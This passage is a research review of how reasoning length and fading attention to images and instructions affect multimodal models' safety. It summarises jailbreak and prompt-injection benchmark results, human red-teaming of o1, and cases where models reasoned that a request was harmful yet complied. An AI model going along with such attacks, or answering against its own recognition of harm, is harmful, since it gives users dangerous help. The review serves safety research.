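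The researchers also varied reasoning length within each model. They calculated the average difference in activations between long and short reasoning traces, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it ran to lengthen or shorten the reasoning. In one example, longer reasoning reduced the share of attention on the image and increased the share on the instructions. If the extra tokens had only diluted attention, both shares would have fallen, so the attention scores must also have changed. However, the added activations could have shifted attention directly, independently of length.

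Accuracy generally rose with reasoning length at first and then fell. It peaked at shorter lengths on perception tasks than on mathematics. The tests only covered lengths up to about 300 tokens for perception and 600 for reasoning.

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of reasoning by interrupting it at commas, full stops or line breaks and asking for an immediate answer. They tested the reasoning models R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 on four benchmarks. Some reasoning improved accuracy considerably, but the gains levelled off and then partly reversed. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak. Of Vision-R1's errors, 55% were mistakes about what the image showed and 33% were mistakes in logic.

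Many of the wrong answers had been correct at some earlier stopping point, which the researchers took as a sign that further reasoning had misled the model. They acknowledge that this measure is loose, since it counts an error as recoverable if any of several interruptions produced the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, some of those early answers would be right by chance.

To test whether declining attention to the image caused the errors, Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning. In the one example they plot, from Vision-R1, attention on the image rose sharply each time. Average accuracy across models and benchmarks was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Some of the rise in attention occurs simply because a second copy doubles the number of image tokens. In the example with equal scores, a second copy at 2,000 tokens would raise the image's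 share of attention from 11% to 20%.

The researchers also tried inserting only a sentence such as "I need to see the image". This added no image tokens, but attention on the image rose and accuracy improved somewhat. So the model could still use the original image late in its reasoning, after it had largely stopped attending to it.

The text of reasoning traces shows a similar change. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, divided traces into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark passages that questioned the model's reading of the image and passages that questioned its argument. Doubts about the image became steadily rarer as the trace went on, while doubts about the argument peaked near the middle. Attention in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking also shifted from the image to the reasoning as the trace progressed. When the researchers hid important parts of the images, the traces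 contained more doubts of both kinds, but the models still seldom declined to answer.

### Drift from instructions

Early work on fading instructions studied conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a text-only chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt (instructions an operator places before a conversation), such as "Always reply in French." For each round, the researchers replaced the last message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the reply followed the prompt. In 200 conversations of eight rounds each, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on and began to follow the other copy's. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Both models are now several generations old.

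In the one LLaMA2-7B attention head plotted in that study, the system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Simple dilution, with equal scores for all tokens, would have made the share fall smoothly regardless of who had written the text. The pattern suggests that text from the other speaker drew attention away from the instructions, and that a single long answer might not weaken them much. The evidence is limited to one head in 12 conversations.

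Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, offers a theory of how text-only models forget a prompt. The method is to run a model twice, with two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, and to measure the distance δ between its internal activations in the two runs. Because the later text is identical, any remaining difference must come from the prompts. Xiang proves that after t tokens of shared text

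δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. The 1/t comes from dilution, as in the table at the start of this section. The logarithmic factor comes from relay: later tokens take information from the prompt and pass some of it on, which slows the forgetting.

The theorem covers models that normalise their activations before each attention and feed-forward step, as most current language models do. It assumes that attention scores stay within fixed bounds, which this design guarantees, and that activations stay away from zero before normalisation, which Xiang checked on sample texts but did not prove in general. Under these conditions, the bound shrinks to zero as the text grows, and so does the prompt's own influence on the next token, given the text so far.

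The bound is uninformative at practical lengths. Xiang notes that it becomes informative only when t is far larger than P times a factor that depends on how widely the attention scores vary. In the early layers of the trained Pythia-160m model, that factor is more than 10 million, so even a 26-token prompt would require hundreds of millions of tokens.

The evidence for forgetting at ordinary lengths comes from Xiang's measurements on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Beyond the first layers, the part of the difference between two prompts that was common to different continuations shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the length of the text and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, 20% to 28% of it remains when the text is ten times as long. The difference faded at about the same rate whether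 the two prompts were unrelated or differed by one word. Training sped up the forgetting, since the difference faded more slowly in untrained models with the same design.

The shared text in these measurements was human writing unrelated to either prompt. In ordinary use, the model writes the text in response to the prompt, so the text reflects much of what the prompt asked for. A model that has written ten sentences in French is likely to continue in French, even if the original instruction no longer has any direct effect. Refusal may work in the same way. After a model has begun to refuse or comply, its own words may lead it to continue doing so even as the request's influence fades, which would fit the autoregressive consistency described in "Why refusal depends on the first tokens". This is an inference from the theory, since Xiang did not study refusals.

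### When attention weights mislead

A high attention weight does not always mean that a token matters. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) found that LLaVA-OneVision-7B put about 30% of its attention on the first input token, a formatting marker. Blocking all attention to this marker did not make the model's answers worse. Xiang likewise warns that some tokens attract attention without carrying information about the prompt.

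A low attention weight can also be misleading, because information can reach a token indirectly. Gupta and colleagues asked models to name a fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the fruit correctly 65% of the time. When the researchers blocked only the current token's attention to the image while the model wrote the fruit's name, accuracy fell to 33%. When they also stopped all other tokens from passing on image information, it fell to 15%. Some of the image information had therefore come through text tokens, which a plot of direct attention to the image would not show.

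The same experiments show that attention on the image can rise during a response instead of declining steadily. In all four models tested, from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families, attention on the image peaked when the model had to name the fruit. When the researchers reversed the order of the two tasks, the peak moved to the end of the response. With two questions about a chart, attention on the image rose twice. Sammani and Deligiannis averaged attention at each token position across many responses, which can hide late peaks like these because they occur at different points in different responses.

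Models also returned to the instructions when they moved from one task to the next. Blocking the instructions at that moment cut the share of responses that attempted the arithmetic puzzle from about 84% to 0.2% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 1.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The models still needed the instructions after the first answer, even though their attention to their own output had been growing. Responses were limited to 25 tokens for the fruit task and 128 for the others, so it is uncertain whether models return to their instructions as reliably after thousands of tokens.

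Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, measured the influence of the image without using attention weights. They gave three multimodal models harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered nearly all the questions without the instruction, but with it declined to answer 32% on one benchmark and 56% on another. They then corrupted the image and measured how much the score of the model's first token changed. The image had a clear effect on that score even when the model abstained.

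The study describes the image's influence as persisting "throughout decoding", but measured it across the layers of the network at the first generated token. It therefore shows that a model can use an image and still decline to answer, but not whether that influence lasts through a long response.

### From a fading image to a fading refusal

None of the experiments in this section counted harmful answers. Most measured accuracy, hallucination or the use of visual information. Li and colleagues measured how well chatbots followed ordinary instructions, and Xiang measured internal activations. The abstention study comes closest to testing safety, but its questions were harmless. Safety tests with several images have examined attention entropy, or how widely attention spreads (see "Requests spread over several images, turns or tool calls"), and other studies track the refusal signal through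 a reasoning trace (see "Refusal during a long reasoning trace").

Concluding that less attention leads to fewer refusals requires further assumptions. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, which are the same at every token, so the training does not fade as the text grows. But the influence of the information the model needs to recognise a harmful request can fade. Safety rules in a system prompt are more vulnerable to this fading because they are input text, like any other instruction. A model that depends on such rules could drift from them in a long conversation, as the chatbots drifted from replying in French.

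When a model answers immediately, its first few tokens usually determine whether it refuses or complies. These tokens come before or near the peak of attention on the image, so a later drop in that attention cannot explain why the model failed to refuse at the start. The drop could matter for refusals that come partway through an answer, or for a reasoning model that refuses or complies only after a long trace.

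The effect on safety depends on where the harmful content is. If the harm is in the words of the request, a model that loses track of the image still has what it needs to recognise the harm. The extra attention on instructions that Liu and colleagues observed might even help. But even images that show nothing harmful can affect refusals, and in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, blank images increased them. If that effect also faded as the response grew, refusals late in the response could become rarer.

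If the harm is in the image, fading attention to the image could make a response more or less dangerous. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a weapon and asks how to make the object shown. A model that attends less to the photograph may fail to recognise partway through its response that the object is dangerous. It may also lose the visual details it needs to give useful instructions, so that its answer becomes vague or wrong and a judge scores it as harmless. If the model named the weapon in its first sentence, the text already contains the important fact and the image may no longer matter much.

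*The Safety Reminder*, discussed in the opening section, concluded that two multimodal models became better at recognising harm as their responses grew, so the evidence on late refusals does not suggest a simple decline. Attention on the image probably fell, as it does in other models, but the models' own text gave them more evidence of the harm.

Deleting the image partway through harmful requests, as Sammani and Deligiannis did for harmless ones, would test the link directly. Researchers would have the model write the same opening each time, delete the image at different points, and count both late refusals and harmful answers. If deletion led to fewer refusals and more harmful answers, the image must have been helping the model refuse. If it led to fewer harmful answers without more refusals, the image must have been supplying details the model needed to comply. If neither number changed,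 direct access to the image no longer mattered by that point, and fading attention to it could not explain a later rise in risk. Repeating the test with harmful text and a harmless image would show whether the result depended on the image's content.

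## Multimodal reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

Multimodal reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, so any effect of generation depth on safety should be easy to see in them. Developers usually make these models by training an existing multimodal model further, so researchers can send the same harmful requests to both models and compare the answers. Two studies from 2025 did this and found that most of the reasoning models gave harmful answers more often than the models they were built from. But the training changed more than how much the models wrote, and some of the published percentages are easy to misread.

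### Attack success in nine pairs

*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 multimodal reasoning models, along with the starting models for nine of them. Three of the five benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed: FigStep (500 requests), MM-SafetyBench (1,680) and JailBreaKV (280). The table gives the change from starting model to reasoning model in percentage points.

| Reasoning model | Starting model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreaKV | Average |
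|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | +29.0 | +33.8 | +27.9 | +30.2 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | +11.6 | +26.3 | +7.5 | +15.1 |
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +5.0 | +13.1 | +19.6 | +12.6 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Kimi-VL | +6.6 | +13.8 | +11.4 | +10.6 |
| LlamaV-o1 | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | +3.6 | +15.5 | +7.9 | +9.0 |
| Mixed-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +11.2 | +5.6 | +4.3 | +7.0 |
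| LMM-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.5 | +2.0 | +6.1 | +3.9 |
| SophiaVL-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.0 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| MM-Eureka | InternVL2.5-8B | +0.8 | +0.5 | −3.2 | −0.6 |

Attack success rose in 26 of the 27 comparisons. Lou and colleagues report an average increase of 10.57%, which is the mean of those 26 rises in percentage points. Including the one decrease, for MM-Eureka on JailBreaKV, lowers the mean to 10.06 points. In an earlier version of the study with 11 reasoning models, seven of them paired with their base models, they reported 11.53%, the mean of all 21 changes in percentage points.

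The models varied widely around these averages. LLaVA-CoT alone accounts for a third of the total increase, and the other eight models rose by an average of 7.5 points. MM-Eureka hardly changed, since its rate on JailBreaKV fell by only nine requests out of 280. The starting rates also differed. On JailBreaKV, LLaVA-CoT's rate was almost six times that of its starting model (33.6% against 5.7%). Kimi-VL already failed on 80.4% of FigStep requests, so its rate could rise by less than 20 points.

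### Tests of hidden risk

The other two benchmarks test whether a model detects a danger that the user has not stated. SIUO has 167 items in which the picture and the text are each harmless but the combination is not. In one test conversation, a user shares a picture of a fire, says they feel very cold, and asks for the warmest spot to put their hands. Kimi-VL suggested the flames, while Kimi-VL-Thinking discussed the danger in its trace and warned of severe burns in its answer.

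Kimi-VL-Thinking gave safe responses to 35.9% of SIUO items, 10.9 percentage points (about 18 items) more than Kimi-VL. SophiaVL-R1 and Mixed-R1 also gained over their base models, by 11.4 and 10.2 points. But R1-Onevision lost 12.6 points and LLaVA-CoT lost 10.2, and the average change across the nine pairs was only half a point. Writing a reasoning trace therefore did not reliably help these models notice the danger.

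MSSBench, the fifth benchmark, puts requests in both safe and unsafe situations, so a model also loses marks for needless caution. In its chat scenarios, Kimi-VL-Thinking handled 23.7% of the unsafe situations correctly, up from 8.7% for Kimi-VL. It handled 83.3% of the safe ones correctly, down from 91.7%, so part of the improvement was a general increase in caution.

### What the SafeMLRM percentages mean

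*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with the four models they were built from, and called the loss of safety a "reasoning tax". GPT-4o-mini scored each response for harm from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

In the paper's results, jailbreak attacks succeed 28.22% of the time against the starting models and 59.52% against the reasoning models, a rise of 31.30 percentage points, or 111% in relative terms. The abstract instead reports a 37.44% higher success rate for the reasoning models. This matches neither figure for the increase, and the paper does not show how it was calculated, so 31.30 points is the safer number to cite.

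Some of that gap comes from counting harmful text in the traces, but most of it remained when Fang and colleagues scored only the answers (25.89 points).

The results varied greatly between scenarios. For requests about illegal activity, the reasoning models' attack success rates averaged 3.79 times those of the models they were built from. The abstract's figure of 25 times comes from one pair, in which Qwen2.5-VL had a rate below 3% and R1-Onevision a rate above 50%. That ratio is large mainly because Qwen2.5-VL's rate was close to zero. For financial advice, the average harm score on plain text requests was already 4.04 for Qwen2.5-VL and rose only to 4.35 for R1-Onevision.

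The gap between R1-Onevision and Qwen2.5-VL was also widest without an attack. Across the ten scenarios from MM-SafetyBench, their average harm scores were 3.6 and 1.5 on plain text requests, and 4.2 and 3.6 with attack images. Mulberry-Llama, by contrast, scored slightly lower than its starting model on plain text (2.0 against 2.3) but higher with attack images (3.4 against 2.5). A general effect of writing more would not easily explain these opposite changes in the same model.

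### Safe traces with unsafe answers

Lou and colleagues judged the traces and answers of five reasoning models separately. The table shows the share of all responses in which the two verdicts differed. If long reasoning led models to harmful answers step by step, a harmful answer should usually follow a harmful trace.

| Reasoning model | FigStep: safe trace, unsafe answer | FigStep: unsafe trace, safe answer | MM-SafetyBench: safe trace, unsafe answer | MM-SafetyBench: unsafe trace, safe answer |
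|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 29.4% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 30.4% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 30.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 11.9% |
| QVQ-Preview | 46.6% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Skywork-R1V | 37.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.4% |

On FigStep, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the safe traces preceded an unsafe answer. R1-Onevision gave an unsafe answer after 68% of its safe traces and 75% of its unsafe ones, so the verdict on the trace said little about the answer to come. On MM-SafetyBench, only 13% to 22% of safe traces preceded an unsafe answer. (The published FigStep shares for Kimi-VL-Thinking add up to only 91.6%. Its overall attack success rate implies that the missing responses had unsafe answers.)

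A trace counts as "safe" in this table if it contains no harmful content, even if it does not identify the harm in the request. In Lou and colleagues' example, LLaVA-CoT's trace only plans how to answer the question, and the harmful detail appears in the answer. In other cases, a model identified the harmful intent but then described the request as educational or fictional and complied.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer case of a model's answers contradicting its reasoning. On one bias benchmark, VisionReasoner's reasoning trace supported refusal on 64.5% to 68.1% of requests, but the model refused less than 1% of them in its answers. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it if it has not learned to act on that recognition.

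The opposite change, from an unsafe trace to a safe answer, was less common on FigStep but more common on MM-SafetyBench for four of the five models. Fang and colleagues call this self-correction. They put the share of unsafe traces that were self-corrected at 16.9% in the abstract, 16.23% in the introduction and 12.4% in the results, which come from 1,000 sampled requests and three models. They also report in the results that 90.9% of unsafe traces led to unsafe answers, which would leave 9.1% self-corrected. In Lou and colleagues' data, the share ranged from about 9% to 25% on FigStep and from 9% to 31% on MM-SafetyBench.

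### Replacing images with captions

To find out how much of the problem depends on images, Lou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B describe each image and gave four pairs of models the description instead. Attack success fell in 12 of 16 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions involved Llama 3.2 Vision or LLaVA-CoT, which was built from it.

The same data show whether the gap between reasoning models and the models they were built from appears only when the input includes an image. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

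| Pair | MM-SafetyBench, images | MM-SafetyBench, captions | JailBreaKV, images | JailBreaKV, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and R1-Onevision | +13.1 | +16.8 | +19.6 | +16.4 |
| Kimi-VL and Kimi-VL-Thinking | +13.8 | −1.9 | +11.4 | +10.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-CoT | +33.8 | +1.5 | +27.9 | −3.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B and MM-Eureka | +0.5 | +1.7 | −3.2 | +1.1 |

When captions replaced the images, the safety gap between R1-Onevision and its starting model stayed about as large, which agrees with R1-Onevision's poor results on plain text in SafeMLRM. Fading attention to the image cannot explain this gap, since it remains when there is no image. For LLaVA-CoT the gap disappeared, but mainly because its starting model, Llama 3.2 Vision, became much less safe, with its attack success rate on JailBreaKV rising from 5.7% to 44.3%. Llama 3.2 Vision's low rate with images may reflect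 a tendency to refuse when a suspicious image is present, and the reasoning training may have removed that tendency.

A caption also changes the information a model receives. It can mention a danger the model would have missed in the picture, or leave out a detail the model needed. The test therefore compared two ways of presenting a request, and it did not control how much the models wrote in reply.

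### Training as a rival explanation

A reasoning model differs from the model it was built from in its training examples, what its training rewarded, and how much it writes. Any of these differences could weaken refusals. Further training can weaken them even when the data are harmless, because it changes parameters the model also uses to refuse.

Experiments on text-only models support this explanation. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that fine-tuning on logic and commonsense puzzles generally increased harmful behaviour on two benchmarks, HarmBench and AgentHarm. There were exceptions, such as a small model, OLMo2-1B, whose rate on a third benchmark fell by 4 to 5 points. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studied the loss of safety after training on reasoning examples with no harmful content. The examples averaged 2,408 tokens, so the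 training taught the model to write at length as well as to reason. One control used ordinary step-by-step maths solutions instead, but the paper acknowledges that this does not isolate response length, because the source and format of the data also changed.

The training method may matter as much as the data. Among the nine pairs in *Think in Safety*, attack success rose by an average of 18.1 points in the three models that learned to reason mainly by imitating worked examples (LLaVA-CoT, Mulberry-Llama and LlamaV-o1). It rose by an average of 3.3 points in the four that relied mainly on reinforcement learning (Mixed-R1, LMM-R1, SophiaVL-R1 and MM-Eureka). However, the first three were all built from Llama 3.2 Vision, which had the lowest attack success of any starting model on all three benchmarks and so had the most room to get worse.

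Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found a similar contrast in text-only models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only checkable results, such as a correct answer to a maths problem, kept or improved safety while strengthening reasoning. Their theory treats a response as following one of several possible paths r. Let g(r) be the chance that a path earns the reward, s(r) the chance that it is safe, and β the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The best policy multiplies each path's original probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales, which gives

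|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's paths. If a harmful request earns no reward whatever the model writes, w is the same for every path, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. The theory lets the model's behaviour on each prompt change independently, whereas real training changes parameters that all prompts share. So it shows that this kind of reward need not favour harmful answers, but not that maths training will leave refusals intact. Reinforcement learning is no guarantee in multimodal models either: *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) cites evidence that it can substantially weaken their safety.

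Lou and colleagues also showed that training can make a model much safer while it still writes reasoning traces. They fine-tuned R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT on 4,394 examples that included reasoning about safety, and separately on the same examples without the reasoning.

| Attack success rate | Before | Trained with reasoning | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, FigStep | 72.2% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
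| R1-Onevision, MM-SafetyBench | 79.6% | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| LLaVA-CoT, FigStep | 84.8% | 12.2% | 28.6% |
| LLaVA-CoT, MM-SafetyBench | 72.3% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

R1-Onevision, which was trained to reason, had an attack success rate of 15.8% on FigStep, compared with 67.2% for its starting model, which writes no reasoning trace. A model can therefore write a long trace and still have a low attack success rate. Including the reasoning improved safety on FigStep but slightly reduced it on MM-SafetyBench, where the researchers found that long reasoning sometimes led the model to treat a harmful request as neutral.

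### Separating training from length

To separate the two causes, an experiment needs four attack success rates:

| | Answers directly | Writes a trace first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A | B |
| Reasoning model | C | D |

Studies of matched pairs usually report D − A. This difference can be split into two parts:

D − A = (C − A) + (D − C)

The difference in unsafe response rates between a reasoning model and the model it was built from combines the effect of training with the effect of writing a trace. A and B are the original model's rates without and with a trace, and C and D are the reasoning model's rates without and with one. C − A is the effect of training when neither model writes a trace, and D − C is the effect of a trace after training. If A is 20%, C is 35% and D is 40%, training accounts for 15 of the 20 points, and shortening the trace would recover at most 5. If B − A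 differs from D − C, the effect of a trace depends on the training, so neither training nor the trace has a single effect size.

A reasoning model's training may not have covered answering directly, so forcing it to do so could itself change how often it refuses. A cleaner design would train two copies of the same starting model on the same questions and answers, one with reasoning traces and one without. Further copies could learn from shorter and longer versions of the same traces. Experiments that vary thinking length within a single model, covered in "Refusal during a long reasoning trace", address only the second part of the gap.

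### Whether the gap persists in newer models

Two benchmarks include pairs of a reasoning model and the model it was built from. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 3,801 combinations of image and text. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 2,676 requests with two to four images each. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

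| Model without reasoning, and with it | Study | Without | With | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, and a reasoning version | Shi and colleagues | 14.7% | 43.7% | +29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, and its thinking version | Shi and colleagues | 11.3% | 15.3% | +4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Shi and colleagues | 12.8% | 14.0% | +1.2 |
| Kimi-VL, and a later Kimi-VL-Thinking | Chen and colleagues | 74.7% | 78.2% | +3.5 |
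| InternVL3-38B, and Skywork-R1V3-38B | Chen and colleagues | 81.4% | 85.3% | +3.9 |

The gap is in the same direction in all five pairs, but it exceeds 4 points only for the model based on Llama 3.2 Vision, the oldest in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, so this pair comes closest to measuring D − C. The rise in this pair is about 44 of the 3,801 requests, which chance could explain. In the two pairs that Chen and colleagues tested, the starting rates were so high that they had little room to rise.

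Chen and colleagues also point to a third explanation, that a model may appear safe because it did not understand the request. They found that misunderstandings made up 21.3% of Kimi-VL's safe responses and 10.1% of Kimi-VL-Thinking's. As a share of all responses, misunderstandings fell from about 5.4% to 2.2%, a drop nearly as large as the rise in attack success. The reasoning model may therefore have lost little real caution. GPT-5.1, which Chen and colleagues count among the most capable models they tested, also reasons before answering. Its attack success rate was only 15.3%, and 87% of its safe responses were refusals that explained the harm.

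Other recent results are mixed. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found an average safety rate of 56.3% for multimodal reasoning models and 53.8% for the others, but the models in the two groups were not matched pairs. In a test of planning for robots, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports that thinking raised the safety score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 37.4 points and lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by 4.9 and 12.5 points.

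All the matched multimodal pairs use models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is unknown whether the gap exists in the strongest current models.

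## Refusal during a long reasoning trace

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it came from mixes the effect of training with the effect of writing a trace. A cleaner test uses one model and changes only the length of its reasoning trace. Several groups ran this test in 2025, mostly with text-only requests. For harmful requests, longer traces sometimes improved safety and sometimes made no difference. In one family of models, both shorter and longer traces were safer than those of default length.

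### More thinking in OpenAI's o1 models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning. They did no extra safety training and measured how often attacks succeeded at each level of computation.

In many text-only tests, attack success fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. These tests had a clear rule and an obvious way to break it. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker had placed instructions to give a different answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions.

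The results for harmful requests were less consistent. When the researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks, the average score for the worst tenth of responses improved almost steadily with more thinking. But extra thinking made little difference when another AI system rewrote each request, with up to 25 attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the scoring. The rewriting often removed any sign of harmful intent, so an informative answer no longer broke the model's rules. The judge still marked that answer as harmful because it compared it with the original request.

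Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tried successful prompts from each level at the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
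| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The number of attempts hardly changed across the middle three levels, and the other measure hardly changed across the top three, so the benefit did not grow steadily.

At every requested level of thinking except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in cases with a median amount. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops in the longest cases. But a difficult request could cause both the long trace and the failure.

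In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length, so that every length rank covered the same questions. On simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. These questions were harmless, but ranking responses to harmful requests in the same way would show whether failures are more common in longer traces even when the request is the same.

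### Budget forcing in open models

OpenAI disclosed little about how it lengthened the models' reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open text-only reasoning models with a published method called budget forcing. The experimenter sets a token budget for the trace. If the trace reaches the budget, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer. If the model would end its thinking earlier, the software replaces the marker with "Wait,", which makes the model continue. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

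When the researchers scored only the answers, longer thinking helped models follow clear rules, as OpenAI had also found. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at 100 tokens and about 75% at 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret key in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every token budget.

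The trend reversed when the researchers scored the traces instead. On harmful requests, the share of safe traces fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law and explain it by applying the exposure formula from the opening section to each token of the trace.

This result follows partly from the measure, because extending a trace can add harmful text but cannot remove any. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model becomes more likely to produce harmful text as a trace goes on. If nearly all traces were safe at 100 tokens, and each safe trace had a constant 0.3% chance of becoming unsafe with every further 100 tokens, about 62% would still be safe at 16,000.

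The practical risk depends on who can see the trace and what the model can do while writing it. A visible trace can give a user dangerous details even if the model then refuses to answer. Hiding the trace removes most of that risk, but a model that uses tools as it reasons can still do harm. Wu and colleagues simulated tool use by telling models that they could call outside software from within the trace. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all the planted instructions to make unsafe calls at 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% at 8,000.

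### Traces shorter and longer than usual

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) compared four lengths of thinking in six text-only models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. In the "none" condition, the software supplied an empty trace, so the model went straight to its answer. In the "short" condition, it supplied a single sentence stating that the request needed little thought. The default condition let the model think as usual. In the "forced long" condition, the software replaced each end-of-thinking marker with words such as "Wait" until it had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

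The table gives the share of safe responses to 310 harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark.

| Model | None | Short | Default | Forced long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.7% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
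| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |

The default was the least safe condition for every model. Thinking would therefore seem to weaken safety if only "none" and the default were compared, and to improve it if only the default and "forced long" were compared. On 250 jailbreak prompts from another benchmark, the default was again the least safe, but the gain from forced thinking was smaller for most models and only 2.4 points for the 7B model.

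Some of the advantage of not thinking comes from the scoring. Llama Guard judged the trace and the answer together, so an empty trace left fewer places for harmful content. When Jiang and colleagues judged them separately under default thinking, both were safe in 41.1% of responses, and only the answer was safe in another 22.4%. Counting only the answers would therefore give about 64% safe responses, still far below the rates without thinking. The empty trace also removes the reasoning that makes these models useful for mathematics and code.

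The gain from forced thinking is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra text gives a model time to reconsider an unsafe plan. But the word "Wait", used to extend the trace, also prompts the model to reconsider, so the added length may not explain the whole gain. Extending the trace with a neutral phrase would separate the effect of length from the effect of the prompt. The judge could also be less accurate on very long traces, where thousands of tokens of later caution might outweigh an earlier harmful passage. It agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses, but those came from models thinking as usual.

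### Tests with images

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. They measured whether the model correctly named the object in a picture, so an attack succeeded when the model mislabeled the object, not when it gave a harmful answer. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures with small pixel changes designed to mislead AI models, more thinking reduced the error rate only from 46% to 39%.

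McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that extra reasoning helps little if the model has misread the image. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described an altered photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only this description and asked it to choose a label. It chose "seashore" at both low and high thinking effort.

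They then tested the idea on InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter multimodal reasoning model, using budget forcing to set the exact length of its reasoning trace. With the standard vision encoder, thousands of extra reasoning tokens barely improved accuracy on the altered pictures. After they trained the encoder to handle such changes, longer reasoning improved accuracy significantly.

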